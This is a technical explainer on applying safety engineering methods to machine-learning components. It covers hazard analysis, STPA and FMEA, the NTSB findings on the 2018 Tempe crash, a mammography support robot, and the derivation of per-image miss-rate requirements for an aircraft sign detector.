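# Connecting system safety engineering to the design of machine-learning components

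## What safety engineers and machine-learning developers each measure

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, car, ventilator or nuclear reactor, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers have decades of practice in keeping such systems safe, and in some industries the results are very good. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on jet airliners in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

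Many newer systems contain a learned component, which consists of a trained model and the processing placed directly before and after it. The model is the trained function, for example a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. A training algorithm fits the network to examples, so nobody writes down the rules by which it recognises a pedestrian.

Safety engineers and machine-learning developers working on the same system measure different things. Safety engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent and reason from those to the system's individual parts. Developers start with data and try to build a model that scores well on a test.

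### From a possible accident to a limit on each part

Safety engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. The National Academies committee defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on how the system is used. For example, people accept more risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

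Work on a new system starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in unfavourable surroundings; aviation engineers call it a "failure condition". The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This state leads to an accident only if a pedestrian is in the robot's path. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to work out what happens if each part fails, and fault tree analysis to trace a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Neither method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

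Engineers then assess risk by grading each hazard by its worst credible effect. The grade determines how often the hazard may occur, a limit called the safety objective. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives an explicit scale for large transport airplanes, from "minor" (a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew) to "catastrophic" (multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane). For small airplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) set limits that depend on the class of aircraft. The table gives the highest acceptable average probability per flight hour, as an order of magnitude.

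| Aircraft | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Class II: typically several piston engines or any turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Class III: typically over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Class IV: typically commuter airplanes | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
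| Large transport airplanes | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

According to the FAA, the figure of 10⁻⁹, or one event in a billion flight hours, dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA used the same reasoning for the smallest airplanes, starting from a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and about ten catastrophic failure conditions, and arrived at 10⁻⁶. The limit does not depend on size alone, however. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric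 air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

Engineers then use the fault tree to allocate the objective to the parts of the system. If any one of several parts can cause the hazard alone, their failure probabilities must add up to no more than the objective. If the hazard requires two independent failures, their probabilities multiply. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present one time in a thousand and a second failure occurs once in a million flight hours, so the combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the limit for catastrophic failures. A system can therefore be far more dependable than its parts if they fail independently. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however improbable the failure.

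Engineers then check that the system meets its specification (verification) and that a system built to this specification serves its safety purpose (validation). In many industries, the developer collects the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why software gets a level of rigour and hardware a failure rate

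Engineers call failures such as a worn-out pump or a cracked solder joint random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will fail, but across thousands of pumps the failure rate is steady enough for engineers to measure and enter in a fault tree.

Software does not wear out, so when a program fails, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, design or code that was there from the start. Such an error is systematic, meaning that the same circumstances trigger it every time, in every copy. The usual kind of redundancy does not help, since three computers running the same faulty program will all give the same wrong answer. The FAA therefore lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the common causes that can defeat several redundant channels at once.

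Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a software verification company's guide to the main standard for airborne software, says there is no agreed way to calculate how often an undiscovered mistake will cause a failure. Engineers can test every case for a simple device and remove the errors they find. A complex device has too many possible states for this, so the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe.

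An assurance level is a grade of rigour. Aviation has development assurance levels (DAL) from E to A, the car industry has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and other industries use safety integrity levels (SIL). According to Rapita Systems, aviation software whose failure would be catastrophic is level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level E has none.

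An assurance level therefore describes how carefully people worked. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probability. A function with catastrophic failure effects gets both a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and level A, but only because both follow from the same severity grade, and no one has shown that level A software meets that limit.

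### What a test score measures

In supervised learning, the usual method for perception, developers collect inputs and label each with the right answer, for example by drawing a box around every pedestrian in a photograph. A loss function turns the model's mistakes on these examples into a single number. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, to make that number small.

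A network can have a small loss on its training data and still make mistakes on new images, so developers hold back some labelled data, the test data, and score the finished model on it. For a detector, the most useful score is often recall, the share of the objects present that the model finds. If 1,000 test images each contain one stop sign and the model finds the sign in 900, recall is 0.9 and the miss rate is 0.1. Precision is the share of the signs the model reports that really exist, so it falls when the model reports signs that aren't there.

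What developers want from a model is generalization, meaning right answers on inputs it did not see in training. A test score is a fair estimate of that only if the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. Where they do not, there is distribution shift, and the National Academies committee describes three ways in which it comes about:

- The training data cover some of the operating conditions poorly, and the system enters those conditions.
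- Developers trained on simulated scenes, as they often must for rare and dangerous events, and reality looks different.
- Situations that were rare in training become common in use, as when a hospital whose patients are mostly veterans installs a diagnostic model trained at a university hospital.

The last of these follows from the training method. An algorithm that minimises average loss will reduce accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, and the average does not show this. The committee also mentions a model that seemed to tell bears from dogs but relied heavily on snow in the background. The test score could not reveal this as long as the test photographs had the same link between animal and background.

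### Data as an incomplete specification

Verification requires a specification. Engineers write one for a conventional component, and testers can check each clause. The National Academies committee argues that the data serve as the specification for a learned component, because the examples define what it should do. This specification will always be incomplete, since no collection of examples can include every camera image that might occur, let alone every combination of camera image and laser scan. For inputs that the examples don't cover, everyone has to assume that similar inputs call for similar outputs and that the model has learned to produce them.

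*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes separate roles for test and training data. Test data would serve as the requirements specification, drawn up in advance to reflect the conditions of use. Training data would serve as the design specification, which developers may change freely to pass the test. The paper's example for an automated car prescribes a mix of 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Each condition has its own tolerated errors. On fine days, when many people are on foot, the model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians but only 80 percent of vehicles, while on rainy nights vehicles have priority.

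Kuwajima and colleagues observed that, in practice, developers commonly gathered one dataset and split it into a training set and a test set. The two sets resemble each other because they come from the same data, but how well they match the conditions of use remains unknown. A high test score shows that the model has learned the dataset well. It does not measure whether the dataset represents the road, which a safety engineer would ask first.

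### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic: the same image always produces the same output. Its errors are thus systematic, like those of ordinary software, and it may seem odd to give it a failure probability at all. Pai resolves the difficulty by locating the chance in the surroundings. The network's answer to each input is fixed, but which input arrives next is a matter of probability. Add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

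P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum runs over all possible inputs.

As a toy example, suppose that each of the four driving conditions above is a single input and that the network errs only on rainy nights. Its failure probability is then 0.1. If the car moves to a region where half of all driving is on rainy nights, the failure probability rises to 0.5, although the network has not changed. Failure probability depends on both the model and its environment, which is why safety engineers insist on an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work.

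Pai proves that, for a yes-or-no classifier, the failure probability used by safety engineers equals the generalization error used by learning theorists, provided each wrong answer counts as one and each right answer as zero. If every image considered contains the object to be detected, this probability is the true miss rate, which developers estimate as one minus recall on test data. Pai can therefore include the detector's insufficient performance, with a probability, alongside hardware failures in the fault tree of an aircraft system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs at airports. Safety engineers do not assign such probabilities to ordinary software.

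The step is reasonable, but it has drawbacks. One could write the same sum for any deterministic program, but programmers seldom need it because they correct the errors they know of, whereas developers of a neural network expect some errors to remain. A more serious problem is that nobody knows p(x) for the real world, so the true failure probability is unknown, and a test score can stand in for it only as far as the test data are representative. The units also differ. Developers calculate recall over images, while safety objectives count events per flight or per hour, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour. To convert between them, an engineer has to know how many wrong outputs, and in what order, make one hazardous event.

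### The gap between the two professions

The National Academies committee illustrates the gap between the two fields with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The best accuracy it gives is 97.0 percent. That is an error rate of 3 percent, thirty million times the 10⁻⁹ that the committee calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems.

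The comparison is rough. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and is probably a "top-five" score, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to catastrophic failures, and aviation states it per flight hour, not per picture. The limit for a minor failure condition is a million times looser. The committee's conclusion that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone does not depend on these details. Even if the 3 percent error rate were halved five times, it would still be about a million times too high for the catastrophic case. System designers have to make up the difference, for instance with radar that still works when the camera fails, or with a component that reliably signals when its output is uncertain.

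The two groups also work differently. According to the National Academies committee, machine-learning researchers look for general solutions that work across many environments, so their data define the conditions of use only implicitly. They improve components in isolation and rarely write formal specifications or analyse failure modes. Safety engineers expect both, and they expect a separate team to check the work. For a learned component, the committee wants that team to collect its own data. The committee found that the two communities have little contact and that, as a result, machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. Safety specialists are sceptical of machine learning, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of it.

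### What a recall figure leaves open

Better scores do not remove the problem, because reliability and safety are different properties. The chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the higher pressure makes the explosion worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safe. Recall, like wall thickness, indicates how reliable a component is, not whether the system stays safe when the component fails.

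Two detectors for the airport signs in Pai's example could both have a recall of 0.9 but miss signs in different ways. One might miss single frames at random, while the other finds every sign except when the sun is low, and then misses the same sign in frame after frame. Pai's system looks at twelve successive images before it decides whether a sign is there, so the scattered misses would hardly affect it, but the second detector would leave the crew without a warning at about one sign in ten. The effect of a miss also depends on where it happens. Missing a sign while the aircraft stands still does no harm, but the same miss at taxiing speed, a few seconds before a closed taxiway, may be dangerous.

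The limit on missed alerts also depends on whether anyone else is watching for the signs. In Pai's example, the pilot watches for them and the detector is only a backup. This is partly why a missing alert ranks as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the aircraft taxied without a pilot, the limit could be far stricter for the same detector with the same recall.

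## Tracing hazards to the outputs of a learned component

Hazard analysis can show which of a model's mistakes matter by working back from possible harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method, suits this task because it treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if one of them acts on wrong information about the situation. A model's mistake usually causes harm in this way.

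### STPA, from losses to requirements

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into five steps and applies it to automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a collision is close and the driver does not react in time.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which for the braking system are damage to the car, damage to things around it and injury to people. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the car approaching an object too fast to stop before reaching it.

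The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure that shows each controller, what it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. Here the braking software sends commands to the brakes and receives feedback from cameras and radar. Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the state of the world, such as "the lane ahead is empty". In many systems a learned component supplies that picture.

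In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action, which for the braking system could look like this:

- The software does not brake although a pedestrian is in the lane.
- It brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes for the pedestrian, but too late.
- It starts to brake in time but releases the brakes before the car has stopped.

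The fourth step looks for causal scenarios, the reasons why a controller might act unsafely or why the system might not carry out a correct command. Suppose the software does not brake for a pedestrian because its process model contains no pedestrian in the car's lane. The detector may have missed her, placed her in the next lane or found her too late, or a later filter may have thrown away a correct detection. The analysis reaches the learned detector only at this point, when it can specify which misses are dangerous. Here, the dangerous output is a failure to detect a pedestrian in the car's lane until the car can no longer stop, and a recall figure does not show where the pedestrian was or how long the miss lasted.

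The last step turns each scenario into a safety requirement. For example, the detector must report a pedestrian in the lane before the car comes within its stopping distance.

A model can also be the controller. In the braking system that Qi and colleagues analysed, a network chooses the braking action directly. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. A wrong output from this network is an unsafe control action, so analysts identify it one step earlier in the analysis.

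### What failure modes, fault trees and guide words add

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the failures of each part up to their effects. For an object detector, the list of failures would include missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, giving it the wrong class or position, and reporting it late. A fault tree also shows how failures combine. In a test car with a human supervisor, for example, a missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the supervisor also fails to brake.

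A third family of methods uses guide words to help analysts imagine what could go wrong. The oldest is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A team combines an item, a parameter and a guide word to describe a possible deviation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of "valve", "flow" and "too much". The team then discusses the deviation's possible causes and its consequences.

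The same paper notes that the standard list has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so analysts have to adapt it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds that there is no systematic way to do this. The result depends on the team's skill, and the number of deviations can become too large to examine. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified HAZOP for perception, whose deviations reflect both the limits of sensors, for example in bad weather, and the typical errors of learned models. It traces how these produce a wrong picture of the world that could lead to a dangerous decision.

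CV-HAZOP applies guide words to computer vision to find scenes that are difficult for an algorithm. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts worked on it for a year. The result was a public checklist of more than 900 hazards, which *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* later put at over 1,000. Developers can compare a test dataset with the checklist to see which hazards the dataset lacks.

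In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) tested whether the list describes real difficulties. They marked its hazards in two well-known test datasets, Middlebury and KITTI, and ran six stereo algorithms that were popular at the time. Stereo algorithms estimate distance by comparing the images from two cameras. Performance was clearly worse where a listed hazard was present than on average, so experts can predict much of what causes such algorithms to perform poorly. A neural network may also fail because of things that no expert would list, such as one model's use of snowy backgrounds to tell dogs from bears.

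In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) recommend using the catalogue to judge how thorough a set of test data is. They warn that developers who fill the gaps with artificial images must show that results on those images carry over to real ones. Artificial images can look realistic to a person and still differ statistically from camera images. Kuwajima and colleagues see the number of hazard combinations as another obstacle. With 900 hazards there are about 400,000 pairs and 121 million sets of three, so no dataset can contain them all.

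### Weaknesses that need a trigger

ISO 21448, a car-industry standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls the weakness behind such a hazard a functional insufficiency. The weakness may be in the specification, if the designers never considered some situation, or in performance, if a component cannot do what they required. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the surroundings that makes the weakness cause hazardous behaviour.

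Suppose a camera-based detector performs badly when the sun is low. The car can drive for months without consequence. One evening it turns west and glare, the triggering condition, fills the image. The detector loses the car in front, so the software does not brake for it. An accident follows only if the car in front slows down. To make the car safer, developers can improve the detector, add a sensor that glare does not affect, or keep the car off the road when the sun is low.

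This vocabulary fits learned components well. Nobody can individually list the inputs that make up Pai's failure probability, but a triggering condition such as "low sun ahead" describes a whole group of them. Engineers can then estimate how often the group occurs and collect test data for it. The method works only for groups that someone can describe, and a network may also fail on scattered images with nothing recognisable in common.

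### Following the causes into data collection and training

Developers learn little about what to change from a causal scenario that ends with "the detector missed the person". The reason may lie in the training data, the training method or the design of the network, and an analysis of the finished car in traffic will not find it. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that most covered only operation and none looked inside the model. By their table, only two also covered development.

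Their extension, DeepSTPA, keeps the five steps but enlarges the control structure in two directions. It adds the development stages of data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. The developers become controllers, and their decisions become control actions that can be unsafe. For the braking network, one such action is specifying an incomplete reward function. If the developers forget to penalise an undesirable behaviour, training won't teach the network to avoid it, and the car may brake wrongly years later. Another is choosing a bad training setting. Ordinary STPA would find neither, because its diagram doesn't include the developers.

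DeepSTPA also divides the network into its layers. In one entry, a convolutional layer, which scans the image through a small moving window, can pass on too little information if the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. In another, the network's estimate of the reward each action will bring can differ from the true value. Qi and colleagues trace this error to causes such as poor generalization or rewards that come too rarely during training. Their remedies include more varied training data and additional, more frequent rewards.

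The extension into development is the more convincing half, because a reviewer can compare a reward function with the list of hazards and see what is missing. The entries for layers are harder to use, since nobody can tell from the size of a window which pedestrians the network will miss. The remedies are standard advice for training any such network, and they include no criterion for when the developers have done enough. Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA finds hazards and causes "comprehensively" where STPA finds them "partially", but they base this on their own qualitative comparison, without a count of hazards or a second team of analysts. They also rate their method as slower and more difficult than STPA.

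### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors.

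The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her from then on, but its classification of her kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
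| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These changes were dangerous because of how another part of the software predicted where an object would go. It combined the object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. Each change therefore left it with no record of the woman's movement, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane the whole time. When the software classed her as "other", it gave her no goal either, so it assumed that she would stay where she was.

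Even the right label might not have been enough, because the designers had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system assigned such pedestrians no goal, so it could predict their path only from their measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

At 1.2 seconds the software detected that a collision was imminent. Another rule then delayed the system's response for one second if avoiding the collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the system checked the danger and waited for the operator to act, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because the system sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and sudden hard braking is itself a hazard.

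When the one second was over, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the designers' third rule did not allow the system to brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, with the car moving at 39 mph.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered, because at 5 m/s³ the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking under this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the same maximum braking and Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³, it would have been roughly 23 mph.

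The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo's simulations suggested that a standard car, with that braking active, might have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

### What an analysis would have required

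The NTSB's findings contain the information needed for an STPA, although the NTSB did not carry one out. The loss is a death, and the hazard is a car on course to hit a person with too little distance left to stop. The unsafe control action is the missing or late brake command. The table shows a reconstruction of the requirements that would follow from the causal scenarios, next to the changes that the NTSB reports Uber made after the crash.

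| Cause | Requirement | Uber's later change |
|---|---|---|
| The label for the same person keeps changing | Component: classify a person pushing a bicycle consistently, or report that the class is uncertain | New software classified her correctly in a simulation |
| A new label erases earlier positions | Interface: keep an object's positions when its class changes | Earlier positions are kept |
| The predicted path depends on a class that may be wrong | Interface: predict motion from measured positions for every class, and expect people to cross anywhere | Predictions use both the class and all earlier positions |
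| Braking waits for one second | Controller: start to brake while checking the danger | No more waiting |
| No hard braking once a collision is unavoidable | Controller: brake to reduce the impact speed | Emergency braking now does this |
| The Volvo's braking is off | Interface: separate the radar frequencies and decide which brake command has priority | Both done, and the Volvo's braking stays on |

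Only the first requirement concerns the model's accuracy. A better classifier would have helped, but so would a tracker that kept the positions, even if the classifier had made the same errors. The requirements also affect each other. Uber added the one-second pause because of false alarms, and perception then had to recognise real dangers a second earlier. Whoever specifies the detector therefore has to set its false-alarm rate and detection time together, taking the braking rules into account. Uber told the NTSB that removing the pause, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

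This scenario was foreseeable, although such a table is easy to write after a crash and an analysis done beforehand would have produced many other scenarios too. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions and were trained for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have expected. In Uber's own simulation, which replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018, the new version recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much each fix contributed.

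### A robot that supports patients during mammography

In Tempe, the human operator was meant to catch the system's mistakes. A project in York faces the same difficulty of relying on people to do this. It relies on two people, neither of whom supervises robots full-time. Its prototype, MammoBot, has two robotic arms that hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. Thermal sensors estimate the patient's posture, and the arms use force sensors to regulate how firmly they hold her.

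In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to set out the procedure as eight stages. They then examined it with SHARD, a method related to HAZOP for computer systems. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission (acting when not required), early, late and value (a wrong quantity). For the stage at which the robot determines the patient's posture, the guide words lead to questions such as what happens if the estimate is wrong, or if the robot accepts it before the patient has stopped moving.

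The team used STPA to analyse the people's actions, treating the radiographer and the patient as controllers who can also act unsafely. For example, a radiographer may approve a movement without checking its safety margins, and a patient may move too soon or not mention pain. The team also identified seven errors that can occur at any stage, including trusting the automation too much. Training is a weak remedy for patients' errors because a patient would encounter the robot only once every three years.

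The two analyses tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. Originally, the robot had to hold a posture to within 5 mm. The revised version adds that the posture must have been stable for a minimum time before the robot assists, and that the robot must pause if the posture becomes unstable. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

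Some of the requirements apply directly to the output of the perception component. The robot must not adjust its grip while confidence in the posture estimate is low, and it must show the radiographer when an estimate is still provisional. To meet these requirements, the component has to report a reliable confidence figure along with each posture estimate.

Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than broken parts. This is plausible, but it is partly a result of their decision to limit the STPA to human actions. They acknowledge that the study relies on a model of the procedure and expert opinion, with no observations of a robot in clinical use, and that the severity ratings are qualitative. They present the requirements as a starting point for testing.

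### Rating safety and security risks together

People can also deliberately cause a model to fail. A sticker on a car, for instance, may cause a network to classify the road as empty. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) therefore combines the car industry's procedures for safety and security. The safety procedure rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and whether someone could still prevent the accident. The security procedure rates a threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is.

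They applied both to five weaknesses of camera-based perception networks: poor generalization, heavy demand for computing power, opaque reasoning, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small disturbances. The importance of a weakness sometimes depended on whether they were considering safety or security. They judged implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, to be a fairly minor safety problem but a greater security problem, because an attacker could provoke them. Poor generalization and sensitivity to disturbances were serious for both. The high security risks included the sticker and manipulated images in the training data.

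Pavlitska and colleagues state that these ratings are subjective. They relied on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts. The results are therefore more useful as a list of what to investigate than as a ranking. The analysis also starts from general weaknesses of neural networks rather than the hazards of a particular car. It can identify poor generalization as dangerous, but it can't determine which missed objects, at which distance, would cause that car to crash.

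### Does FMEA suit a model at all?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems. Both come from hardware engineering and assume that failures are random, so they will not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures in software and models. FMEA also covers only defects in single components and misses behaviour that emerges from the whole system. Khlaaf recommends frameworks that start from the system, such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety.

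McDermid and colleagues, who were not replying to Khlaaf, allow for FMEA in their eight-phase process for autonomous systems. The first five phases run largely from the top down, from the operating context through hazardous scenarios and safety requirements to the design. The sixth runs from the bottom up and may include a classical FMEA, alongside an analysis of model failures such as missed or misclassified objects. Its findings can change the plan for keeping the system safe. Khlaaf's position is closer to this than it first appears, because Khlaaf also says that engineers should use FMEA within a more general risk framework.

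Whether FMEA has any use for a component without a random failure rate remains disputed. An analyst can list a detector's wrong outputs and trace their effects without a failure rate, but needs one to rank those outputs by probability. For a model, that probability depends on the operating environment. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strong against an FMEA that relies on hardware-style failure rates or is the only analysis used, and weaker against one used as a checklist.

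The Tempe crash shows how such a checklist can fail. An analyst who considered the classifier alone might have written "reports a bicycle instead of a pedestrian" and judged the effect small, since the car should avoid both. The danger came from repeated label changes combined with a tracker rule that the classifier's worksheet would not mention. A diagram of the control structure shows that the tracker depends on the label, so an analyst who had one would have reason to add "label changes from one moment to the next" to the list of failure modes and could trace its effect to the brakes.

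## Deriving error-rate requirements from a system safety objective

Hazard analysis identifies the wrong outputs that can cause harm, but developers also need to know how often a model may produce them. They cannot take this rate directly from the safety objective, because the objective does not apply to single images. Pai shows how to derive it, using an aircraft emergency braking system as an example. The derivation ends with a testable requirement that the detector find the sign in at least 90 percent of the images that contain one.

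### The system and its twelve images

The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards an area marked by a "no entry" sign, such as a one-way taxiway or a road that crosses their path. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft films the scene, and pre-processing turns the video into images like those in the training data. The sign detector, a convolutional neural network, reports whether each image contains a "no entry" sign. Post-processing confirms a sign if enough of twelve successive outputs are positive, in any order. The braking controller then alerts the crew through the flight warning system. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the alert.

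The requirements apply both to the learned component as a whole, which must confirm signs, and to the detector inside it, which must find them in single images.

The number of images, twelve, follows from the time available to the detector. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s) and brakes at up to 6 m/s², the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the detector must work from 85 metres away. In a rough reconstruction, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector, so twelve images correspond to about ten per second.

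### From the fault tree to one missed sign in 5,000

The alert can malfunction by sounding when there is no sign or by staying silent when there is one. Either failure is classified as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree traces the malfunction back to the flight warning system, the braking controller, other hardware and the learned component. It includes the detector's wrong outputs but not errors in conventional software. No component in the chain has a backup, so any single failure disables the alert.

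Pai takes the probability budget from an earlier analysis of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The budget for the learned component is 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, or 10⁻⁴ per hour over the assumed four-hour flight, which is a tenth of the limit for the whole alert function. An aircraft meets two "no entry" signs per flight on average, so the per-flight figure is divided by two to give 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign.

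Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing when all the equipment works but the detector did not find the sign, and this is the failure to expect from a learned component.

### From missed signs to missed images

Suppose the post-processing needs at least six detections among the twelve images. The component then misses the sign if the detector misses it in seven images or more. Assume that the detector misses it in each image with the same probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

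P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. There are 792 ways to have exactly seven misses, and with p = 0.1 each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Their combined probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the cases with eight or more misses raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The total reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which puts the total a factor of four below the objective. By this calculation, a component that misses one sign in 20,000 can use a detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten.

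The limit depends heavily on the confirmation rule. Solving the formula for several rules gives these values:

| Detections required among 12 | Misses that lose the sign | Highest miss probability per image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.08 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.12 |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.17 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 |

Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, though they acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. A Poisson distribution models counts of rare events with no upper limit, whereas a window of twelve images can contain at most twelve misses. Under a binomial distribution, their rule and a miss probability of 0.19 give a failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective. Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the confirmation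 rule, and the rest from how they calculated the limit.

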